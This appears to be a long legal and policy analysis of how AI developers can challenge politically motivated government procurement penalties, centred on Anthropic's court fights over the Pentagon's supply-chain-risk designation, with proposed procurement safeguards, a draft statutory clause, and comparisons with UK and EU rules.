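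On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions go well beyond the two uses at the centre of the dispute. He may have meant Anthropic's existing terms, since the two sides never signed the version in which Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. When the interviewer asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

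Less than two weeks later, the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a serious threat to systems that encrypt confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI then said the discoveries were theirs, according to 444's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026). The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was acting on Anthropic's security research while the department still officially regarded the company as a national security threat.

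## How to challenge a punitive decision

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures in two federal courts. A judge in California later ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech. Appeals judges in Washington found no connection between Anthropic's speech and the measure they reviewed. A developer that lost business after hiring a critic would have to prove a similar case, probably with weaker evidence. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted their reasons on social media, which officials rarely do.

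The developer has to identify what it did that the law protects, what officials did to it, and whether it was already doing business with the government. It then has to show that officials punished it because of the protected act. It also needs a court with the power to help, and often an early order from that court, because it can lose a contract long before the case ends.

### The protected act and the official response

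The First Amendment protects speech and association, so a developer should be able to rely on it if officials punish it for publishing a critic's findings or working with her. Nobody seems to have tested that argument in a case about an AI reviewer. The government would probably reply that choosing a testing firm is an ordinary business decision. Its lawyers made a similar argument against Anthropic, claiming that the First Amendment did not cover statements connected to a contract negotiation. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, because Anthropic had been publicly debating how far the government should go in using AI.

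Courts are more likely to protect speech on matters of public concern, and trying to reach the public helps show that speech meets this description. A developer that hires a critic in secret to avoid retaliation may therefore have a weaker claim if the government retaliates anyway.

The official act must be serious enough to "chill a person of ordinary firmness". Losing a large contract would qualify, but an insult in the press usually would not. Katie Moussouris would therefore struggle to sue over the "radical Democrat" remark alone.

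### Why existing contractors are safer than bidders

The Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to government contractors in two rulings in June 1996. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the commissioners of a Kansas county ended the contract of Keen Umbehr, a rubbish haulier, after he criticised them. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois city removed a towing company from its call-out list after the owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and supported an opponent. The Court ruled 7–2 in both cases that contractors can sue when officials end such a relationship because of the contractor's speech or political loyalties. *O'Hare* is useful to AI developers because the towing company had a place on a list but no guaranteed work, much like a developer whose model appears in a government catalogue.

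A contractor who speaks out can still lose. In *Umbehr*, the Court applied a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher who criticised his school board. Judges weigh the value of the speech against the government's interest in running its services well. Lin thought this test was too generous to the government in Anthropic's case, because officials had gone well beyond ending a contract by ordering a boycott and labelling the company a danger. She added that Anthropic would have won even under *Pickering*. If an agency simply declined to renew a contract, courts would apply the *Pickering* test, which is easier for the government to meet.

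Companies bidding for their first contract are less certain of protection, because the Court in *Umbehr* expressly declined to decide whether they have it. In *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006), a federal appeals court let a construction company sue over a rejected bid although it had never worked for the city. Another appeals court had refused to extend protection that far in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999). An official who wants to punish a developer might therefore do so before it wins its first contract, when the legal risk is lower.

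### Proving what caused the decision

Officials often have several reasons for a decision, and sometimes only one of them is unlawful. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher, citing his call to a radio station about a dress code and his obscene gestures to students. The call was protected speech, but the Court did not want a teacher to keep his job because of such a call if the board would have dropped him anyway.

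Under the resulting test, the challenger must show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. Proving that it could have is not enough, which matters because an agency can nearly always find a lawful reason for changing suppliers.

Useful evidence includes hostile statements by the decision-makers, changing explanations, skipped procedures, the timing of the decision, and better treatment of similar suppliers. A stray remark may count for little. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 appeal over an executive order affecting federal unions, in which the hostile language appeared only in talking points issued with the order. The appeals court found that the government would have issued that order anyway. The remark about Moussouris looks even weaker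 as evidence, because nobody has identified the speaker or linked that person to a decision.

The legal claim a company chooses affects which evidence a judge will consider. When a company argues that an agency acted unreasonably, the judge mostly looks at the agency's own file. A constitutional claim can let in emails and testimony from outside that file, which are more likely to contain an official's real reason.

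### When officials pressure a developer to drop the reviewer

A reviewer may have her own claim if officials try to make a developer drop her. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop working with it and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten its business partners to suppress its views.

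In an AI case, the reviewer would be in the NRA's position and the developer in the insurer's. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company understood the message as a threat. An official who tells a reporter that a reviewer is a partisan has probably only criticised her. If the official tells a developer that its licence depends on dropping her, the reviewer has a much better case.

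A reviewer may find it hard to prove that government pressure led a developer to drop her, because the developer has the evidence and may want to stay on good terms with the government. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that people seeking an order against government pressure must connect particular officials to the harm and show that it is likely to happen again. If the developer gives no reason for dropping her, she has almost no evidence connecting an official to the decision.

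Someone who challenges a punitive decision can realistically aim for a court order that stops the pressure, but is unlikely to get compensation from the official personally. In 2025 an appeals court held that Maria Vullo, a former New York regulator sued by the NRA for pressuring insurers to cut ties with it, was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Federal officials have even stronger protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot sue them personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation.

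### Choosing where to bring the case

Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had used two laws, and disputes under different laws can go to different places. A company challenging an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 must file in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

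| Complaint | Where to take it | Main deadline | What the company can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation, or an unlawful agency decision | Federal district court | Usually six years, but delay undermines a request for urgent help | An order blocking or cancelling the decision |
| Exclusion under § 4713 | D.C. Circuit | 60 days from notice | An order cancelling the exclusion |
| An unfair competition | Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Usually 10 days | A recommendation that the agency redo its decision |
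| An unfair competition | Court of Federal Claims | No short fixed deadline, though delay can be fatal | A binding order, or the cost of bidding |
| A broken contract | The contracting officer, then an appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims | Six years to claim, then 90 days to go to the board or 12 months to the court | Money |

A company that challenges an agency decision as unlawful normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act. It must show that the decision was final and that the agency exceeded its powers, ignored required steps or gave no sensible explanation. Judges can also reject a false explanation. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the official reason for adding it appeared contrived.

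The government will often argue that a suit over a lost contract belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2025, in disputes over cancelled research and education grants. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages for a broken contract, but it does not hear ordinary First Amendment retaliation suits. A developer should therefore ask a district court to remove the unlawful penalty, not to order the agency to pay or carry out the contract.

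#### Bid protests

A bid protest challenges the way an agency ran a competition. A company that objects to the published terms must file its protest with the GAO, Congress's audit agency, before offers are due. Most other protests must be filed within 10 days of when the company knew or should have known about the problem. If the agency owes a losing bidder an explanation of the result, the company has to request it within three days of learning that it lost, and can then protest up to 10 days after getting it.

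A protest can stop the winner from starting work if the GAO notifies the agency within 10 days of the award, or within five days of the date offered for a required explanation, whichever is later. The company should file at least a day before that deadline to leave time for the notice. The agency can override the pause if it documents an urgent need. The GAO normally rules within 100 days.

Many AI developers could not use this route. The GAO generally does not require an agency to exercise a renewal option, and it has only a limited role in reviewing "other transactions" such as the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies. Developers that sell through another contractor may also be unable to protest. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), the federal appeals court that hears contract disputes held that an AI company could not protest over work it hoped to do as a subcontractor,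 because it was not an actual or prospective bidder for the government contract.

#### Unofficial bans

Courts have long required agencies to be open when they bar contractors. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), military contracting officers rejected a dairy supplier because an audit had raised doubts about its integrity, and told it about the accusation only after it had lost the work. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to hear the charge and answer it.

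To prove de facto debarment, a company needs an official statement that the agency will not deal with it, or a pattern of refusals that amounts to the same thing. One lost contract is rarely enough. In a February post, Trump said the government "will not do business with them again", which is an unusually clear example of such a statement.

A company that proves it should have had a hearing may get one without getting the penalty lifted. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have let Hesai, a Chinese company, respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. As Lin noted, the judges sent the matter back to the department but left the label in place.

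### Getting an early order

When a company asks for an early order, the judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not later repair, and how the order would affect the government and the public. Judge Lin granted Anthropic an early order on March 26, 17 days after it sued.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the harm to Anthropic, which MeriTalk quotes them as calling a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. A civilian agency that dropped a developer over a critical report would find it harder to make that wartime argument.

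The court agreed to move quickly but still took 200 days to rule. By then, the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its offices to remove Claude had passed. The department had also reaffirmed its decision on June 3, and Anthropic had filed a second, "protective" petition against the new decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). A company that challenges only the original decision risks being told that its case is out of date.

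### Why Anthropic won in California

On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. The day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties in posts that also attacked the company's ideology. The memo meant to justify the designation came one business day after the posts, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day.

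The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin pointed out that the disputed limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, while officials vetted and praised the company. Nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument became public. The government also said it feared tampering whatever its contract allowed, from which Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by giving in. That inference is less convincing, since a customer can lose trust in a supplier during a negotiation and not regain it when the supplier backs down.

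Lin also found that Hegseth had misused section 3252. She read its reference to sabotage by an "adversary" as aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreement about contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. It did not discuss milder measures in its letters to Congress. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead.

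The government's explanation also changed within a week. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By March 24 he was discussing only the danger of future updates. Government lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, but they refused to agree to a court order blocking it.

At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no, and Lin answered that the First Amendment already forbids it.

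Anthropic won only some of its claims. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Five agencies that had started to stop using Claude defeated a separate claim about unauthorised penalties because the record showed no final decision from them. A developer suing over a government-wide ban therefore needs evidence of what each agency decided, which may be scarce if the instructions went out by phone.

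Lin cancelled the designation and issued a permanent injunction. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the Washington ruling, reported no further action in the California case.

### Why it lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1 on September 25. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He did not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

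Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it in the law do. Her reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, the government could call an ordinary software supplier a risk because the supplier can cut off customers who don't pay.

On free speech, Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. The department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety for years and kept negotiating after the company published its views. The order of events supports him, because Anthropic lost the business when it refused the term, not when it first spoke about AI safety.

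But the finding of "no causal connection", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report, is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The majority could more easily have defended a finding that the department would have acted anyway, which is the second step of *Mt. Healthy*. Lin was also reviewing different actions from the majority, a government-wide ban and a boycott of Anthropic, which a contract dispute explains poorly.

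The judges deferred to the Pentagon on several other questions. They accepted its wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow, system-by-system review of Claude. They also excused it for not giving Anthropic a hearing first, because the war with Iran began within days. Lin had seen no emergency, since the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new version. Katsas's explanation for the missing hearing would be much less persuasive if the agency had no military role.

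If a developer accepted all of an agency's terms and lost its contract after a critic's report, it could distinguish its case from Anthropic's because the agency could not cite a refused term as its reason. But under the broad reading of "manipulate," if the critic found a dangerous ability and the developer retrained the model to refuse more requests, the Pentagon could cite that change as evidence of a supply-chain risk. Officials would still have to show that the exclusion was necessary, but not that the developer meant harm.

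Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broad legal questions, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely. Morse noted that the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

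### The law firms' cases

Trump's 2025 orders against law firms come closer than the Anthropic dispute to punishing a company for its choice of expert. He attacked WilmerHale for employing Robert Mueller, who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election and its links to Trump's campaign. He attacked Jenner & Block for having employed Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor on Mueller's team. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials and suspended their lawyers' security clearances. They directed agencies to make contractors disclose any business with the firms, and to end contracts connected with the firms where the law allowed.

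A similar order about AI might require every federal contractor to report its dealings with METR. Developers would then understand what the government wanted even before it penalized anyone.

Four firms sued in Washington, and all four won between May 2 and June 27, 2025. Judge Beryl Howell ruled first, for Perkins Coie, followed by John Bates for Jenner & Block, Richard Leon for WilmerHale and Loren AliKhan for Susman Godfrey. The judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, all found that Trump had retaliated against the firms for activity the First Amendment protects, and they permanently blocked enforcement of the orders.

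These cases were easier to prove than most developers' cases would be, because Trump had named his targets and explained his grievances in writing. The firms could also argue that the orders interfered with their clients' right to a lawyer, and nobody has a comparable constitutional right to a particular AI reviewer. Still, the rulings strongly support a company that officials punish for the people it works with, especially if the officials also try to scare away its customers.

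The government appealed all four rulings. In March 2026 it moved to drop the appeals, then changed its mind the next day. Outside groups were still filing briefs that spring. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, argued that the disclosure rules were unconstitutional in themselves because they exposed people to official retaliation. Anyone relying on the 2025 rulings should check what has happened on appeal.

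### Amazon and the JEDI contract

A company that sues over political interference may never find out whether it happened. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon, which had been expected to win, protested in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that Trump had pressed the Pentagon to deny Amazon the contract because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, who also owned the *Washington Post*.

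In February 2020 Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith stopped work on the contract because she thought Amazon was likely to show that the Pentagon had misjudged one part of Microsoft's offer. Companies that suspect political interference should look for ordinary mistakes like this too, because they are easier to prove than interference and can delay a contract just as well.

The Pentagon's inspector general then investigated the award. The staff who had compared the offers told investigators that nobody had pressured them. But the White House claimed a privilege protecting the president's communications, and Pentagon lawyers told senior officials not to answer some questions about their contacts with the White House. In April 2020 the inspector general reported that he could not fully determine what those contacts had been.

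A year later, the court refused to dismiss Amazon's claims about Trump, which might have led to testimony from officials. In July 2021 the department, by then under President Biden, cancelled JEDI and said it no longer met the military's needs. That ended the case before the court ruled on the claims about Trump. Amazon later got much of the business it had wanted when it won a share of a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion, along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

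### An invented case over a $200 million renewal

A developer's contract with a civilian agency ends on May 31, 2027, and the agency can renew it for another year at $200 million. On Monday, May 3, a well-known critic publishes a report that the developer commissioned, which says attackers can trick the model into revealing confidential documents. On Friday, May 7, the agency declines to renew, citing cost.

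The developer's lawyers would first find out when the agency had to decide. If the contract required an answer by May 8, the four-day gap would mean little. They would ask for the agency's reasons in writing and try to establish who made the decision and whether that person had read the report. They would also compare the cost of the replacement. Suppose they find two documents:

- In March, the office using the model recommended renewal and called the price reasonable.
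- On May 5, the official who made the decision wrote to a colleague, "Why are we paying people who hire her?"

This would be a strong case. The email concerns the choice of reviewer, comes from the right person, and was sent two days before the decision. If the replacement also costs more, the official reason looks false.

The agency would best defend its decision by saying it was reacting to the security flaw. A customer must be free to read a safety report and stop buying an unsafe product. Otherwise, a developer could protect a defective model by paying a critic to expose its defects. The developer would reply that the agency cited cost in its letter and did not mention any flaw, that nobody had asked whether the flaw could be fixed, and that officials had not tested the replacement for the same flaw.

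A February budget paper proposing a cheaper supplier would change the likely result. Under *Mt. Healthy*, the email would still show a bad motive, but the agency could argue that it was already planning to switch. Without the email, the developer would probably lose.

The developer should sue in a district court, relying on the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act. It should ask for an early order before the agency commits its money elsewhere. If the agency opens a competition to replace the contract, the much shorter deadlines for bid protests also apply.

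If the developer wins, the judge would probably order the agency to decide again without holding the critic or the publication of her report against the developer. The agency could still consider the flaw itself. The judge probably would not order the agency to renew the contract, because renewal was the agency's option. For the same reason, the developer would have little chance of recovering its lost profit as damages.

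Suppose the renewal would have brought in $40 million of profit, the developer has a 40% chance of winning a lawsuit, and the agency has a 25% chance of renewing if it loses. The lawsuit is worth 0.40 × 0.25 × $40 million, or $4 million, in expected recovered profit. A hard-fought case with an appeal could cost that much. Suing makes more sense if it would also reassure other customers or stop the agency from doing the same thing again.

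### Why a win may not bring back the business

Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and change suppliers by lawful means. An agency that has just lost a case will usually take more care to record a lawful reason for its decision. Officials can also write the next set of requirements so that Anthropic does not qualify.

Anthropic's success in California had another limit, because the section 4713 designation still kept the company out of defence work. That ban covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review says it is unclear whether this includes, for example, an accounting tool that indirectly supports the work, and that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. A court can cancel an official boycott without those contractors having to use the products again.

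A court may also treat a company's continued success as evidence that the penalty did little harm. The Washington judges doubted that the designation had badly damaged Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Lin gave such figures little weight, since the growth came after her order had blocked most of the penalties. A developer that goes to court should therefore record its losses from the first day, including hesitant customers and stalled deals, because an early order can make the damage harder to see.

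## How to write procurement rules that resist political use

A lawsuit can only begin after an official has done the damage, so purchasing rules should make political penalties difficult to impose. No rule can stop a determined president from taking business away from a company he dislikes, but a good one can keep the decision away from his appointees, or at least force them to leave evidence.

### What each safeguard blocks

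Published award criteria stop officials from inventing a reason to reject a company after reading its offer. The criteria should be measurable properties of the product, such as how often a model leaks a test document. Officials can still target a company by writing a criterion it is bound to fail, or a vague one such as "trustworthiness". Published criteria also do little when an agency orders from an existing catalogue without a full competition.

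Letting career officials choose among offers keeps that choice away from people who owe their jobs to the president. Political appointees can still decide whether the agency buys anything, and they can influence career officials' promotions. A president may also reclassify career jobs so that he can dismiss the people in them. The rule should therefore also let career officials set requirements and decide on renewals, since a rule that covered only the scoring of offers would be easy to avoid.

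Written reasons matter most for renewals, because an agency can currently let a contract lapse without explaining why. The decision-maker should sign and date a statement of reasons before the company hears the result. An official could write only "better value", so the agency should have to attach the comparison behind that claim. To limit the paperwork, the rule could apply only to contracts worth more than, say, $5 million a year.

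A log of political contacts would create a record of phone calls that otherwise leave none. Anyone who can influence a purchase would record each approach about a particular supplier from an appointee, the White House or a member of Congress, and the agency would publish the log after the award. The duty should fall on the person who receives the call, because the caller has more reason not to record it. People will still have conversations that they don't log, and the White House may claim that its own are privileged, as it did over the JEDI contract. But if investigators later find a call that an official left out, they can use the omission as evidence.

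Conflict-of-interest rules that apply equally to all reviewers prevent officials from examining only the ones they dislike. An agency would ask the same questions about funding, shareholdings, past jobs and personal ties of every reviewer whose work it considers. METR would have to describe its staff's friendships at AI companies, and Accenture would have to describe its business with Anthropic. Officials could still enforce the rules selectively. If they had to publish each decision to reject a reviewer, outsiders could check whether the agency had accepted other reviewers with similar ties.

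Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can read emails that a company would never see, but a president can remove them. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 in his first week back in office, and a judge who later found this unlawful did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so a rule should give it access to the same files.

### Does keeping politicians out help?

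The best American evidence comes from Carl Dahlström, Mihály Fazekas and David Lewis. Their paper *Partisan Procurement* (2021) compares federal contracts from 2003 to 2015 across agencies where political appointees had more or less influence. Contracts awarded without real competition were most common in executive departments, particularly in the more politicised department-wide offices. Only the politically responsive agencies awarded more of these contracts in battleground states. When the White House changed party, the more politicised agencies also replaced more of their suppliers.

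This suggests that limiting appointees' role reduces favouritism, though the researchers could not assign appointees to agencies at random. Some offices have good reasons to buy without competition, such as a need for specialised equipment, but that would not explain why the pattern follows battleground states.

Lithuania banned companies from donating to political parties in 2012, which allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. Audinga Baltrunaite's *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (2020) found that after the ban, donors' chance of winning a public contract fell by about five percentage points relative to firms that had not donated. The donors' earlier bids also suggested that they may have known how high they could bid and still win. Officials can apparently favor certain firms even in a formal auction, so published criteria are not enough to prevent favoritism.

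Both studies are about rewarding friends. Punishing a critic may work differently, because an official needs to control a whole competition to make a friend win but may need only one objection to make a company lose.

### When the criteria are political

In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke" AI that requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning the models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. The administration argues that taxpayers should not pay for a model that distorts facts to suit a political agenda, and that a customer may set such a condition without regulating what companies sell to everyone else. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to revise their purchasing policies and get more documentation from suppliers.

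The General Services Administration (GSA) then spent most of 2026 trying to turn the principles into contract terms. It published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft would have let the government use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. The GSA dropped both terms in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The table also draws on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

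| | March draft | June draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles, with diversity programmes named as a forbidden dogma | "Ensure" that the model follows them, with no dogma named | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Government tests | Its own, without warning | The same, with the method disclosed only if it penalises the supplier | Tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses |
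| Penalty | The cost of removing the model, with no cap and no chance to fix the problem | The same cost, capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Suspension "at any time", and removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

The final version of GSA's AI contract safeguards applies only when the government buys an AI system, not when a contractor uses one for its own administrative work. It is a temporary departure from the agency's regulations, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow.

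Companies and civil liberties groups had both objected to the principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the June draft. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of that language with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). She thought the requirement was unworkable both technically and as a contract term.

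The remaining wording is still loose. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government should test models for bias, but told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said an official could still try to coerce a supplier, though he thought the shorter version gave officials less opportunity to do so.

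None of these terms mentions reviewers, but an official who wanted to punish a developer for hiring a critic could test its model for ideological content, keep the method secret and suspend the model. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem, but the final wording has no such limit. The change adds little legal power, since an agency can usually end a contract for convenience, but a suspension draws less attention than a termination. The GSA could fix this in the formal rule by publishing what it tests for, running the same tests on every supplier's models, and showing a supplier its results before suspending its model.

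### A review with unpublished rules

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that he asked companies to share such models 30 days in advance, after an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry pushed for 14. The review was meant to find software flaws and warn banks, hospitals and utilities before attackers could use the same models.

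Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that made a lot of sense. But before seeing the final order, he warned that an opaque process could let an administration block a model for political reasons under the pretence of security. The administration later agreed a framework with the companies but did not publish it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that the public could not judge the tests or see who helped design them.

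Agencies have good reason to keep test questions secret, because companies could train a model to pass a published test and attackers could learn where defences are weak. Those risks don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long the review may take or what officials may do with the result, which are the parts an official could abuse.

More reviewers would help too, because officials would find it harder to discredit a finding that several groups had reproduced. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to open testing to universities and "qualified third-party evaluators" (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Someone would still have to decide who is qualified, and that person would need the same safeguards as a purchasing official.

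### A draft clause

None of the safeguards so far directly forbids a penalty for hiring a critic. A legislator could use this wording:

1. An agency may not penalise a supplier because the supplier commissioned, cooperated with or published an independent review of an AI system, or because of the reviewer's opinions or political ties.
2. A penalty includes rejecting an offer; ending, suspending or declining to renew a contract; excluding a product; suspending security clearances; and pressing anyone else to avoid the supplier.
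3. An agency may act on a specific security finding, including one in the review. It must first record the weakness, the evidence for it, why a milder measure would not be enough, and whether competing products have the same weakness. It must give the supplier this record and ten working days to reply. In an emergency it may suspend use at once, for up to 30 days, while it completes these steps. It may withhold classified details from the supplier but not from a court.
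4. An agency may give a review little or no weight because of the reviewer's competence, ties or methods, if it applies the same standard to other reviewers.
5. If a supplier shows that the review or the reviewer contributed to a penalty, a court must cancel the penalty unless the agency proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.
6. The supplier or the reviewer may sue in a federal district court.

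The fifth point uses the standard of proof from US whistleblower law. That standard puts a heavier burden on the government than the *Mt. Healthy* test, under which the company must prove more and the agency needs only ordinary proof. The heavier burden makes sense because the agency holds nearly all the evidence about its own motives.

#### Three tests of the wording

Suppose a critic hired by a developer reports that attackers can make the developer's model reveal confidential files. The agency using the model suspends it that afternoon, then tries the same attack on two rival models. If the attack fails on both, the agency can record this, hear the developer's reply and switch suppliers. If the attack works on all three and the agency drops only the developer that hired the critic, it will struggle to justify the decision. The comparison with competitors is the most important part of the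 exception because, without it, a developer that looked for flaws would lose business to one that did not.

The clause would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, because that dispute was about a contract term, not a review. It should not cover such disputes, since an agency must be able to insist on terms. But the case exposes a gap in the draft. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon could cite retraining that followed a critic's report as manipulation and argue that section 4713 overrides the clause. The second point should therefore say that it covers exclusions under section 4713.

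SentinelOne would also have got no help, because Trump's complaint about Chris Krebs concerned an election, not a review of an AI system. A legislator could extend the first point to cover every employee's past work, but that would turn a purchasing clause into a general ban on political discrimination against contractors. Such a ban may be a good idea, but it would need its own exceptions, for example for employees who work directly on an agency's secrets. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to review decisions about individual clearances.

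### How Britain and the EU do it

British and EU law give bidders somewhat stronger protection than US law, mainly because they restrict the grounds for exclusion and make it harder for an agency to sign a disputed contract. These rules are mainly in the UK's Procurement Act 2023, the EU's 2014 procurement directive and a separate EU directive on remedies.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
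|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Officials must be fair and impartial, but have long been free to treat suppliers differently | Authorities must treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies otherwise | Authorities must treat suppliers equally and act transparently and proportionately |
| Exclusion | Several routes, some without a prior hearing | Listed grounds, after the supplier has had a chance to respond | Listed grounds, and in most cases a chance to show that the supplier has fixed the problem |
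| Pausing a disputed award | A timely protest to the GAO normally stops work, but the agency can override this | A claim filed and notified during the standstill, usually eight working days, stops the agency from signing until a court allows it or the case ends | A standstill of at least 10 days, and a challenge to the award stops the signing until the review body has ruled at least on interim measures |

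A British or European official who wanted to exclude a bidder because of its reviewer would have to cite a listed ground, and hiring a critic is not one. The closest is probably professional misconduct, but it would be hard to classify hiring a critic as misconduct.

These laws have gaps in the same places as American law. British ministers can exclude a supplier they consider a threat to national security. Britain and the EU both exempt some security contracts, and the EU has a separate directive for much of its defence buying. Both also protect companies mainly during a competition, so they would do little for a developer whose customer quietly decided to stop buying AI from it. US legislators could still usefully copy the British pause, because a company that wins its case after a rival has started work often gains little.

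### What Congress and the states are considering

The most ambitious federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. It would require an annual outside audit of developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The bill doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while being one of its major customers.

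The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress it.

Licensing would give officials a new way to block a critic. An under secretary chosen by the Commerce secretary would grant and revoke the licences. The bill requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry but has no similar protection against political pressure. The under secretary could reject an applicant because its plan was not "adequate", a word that leaves a lot of room for judgement. Expert panels would advise on licences, which helps, but the bill should also forbid officials from considering an auditor's political views.

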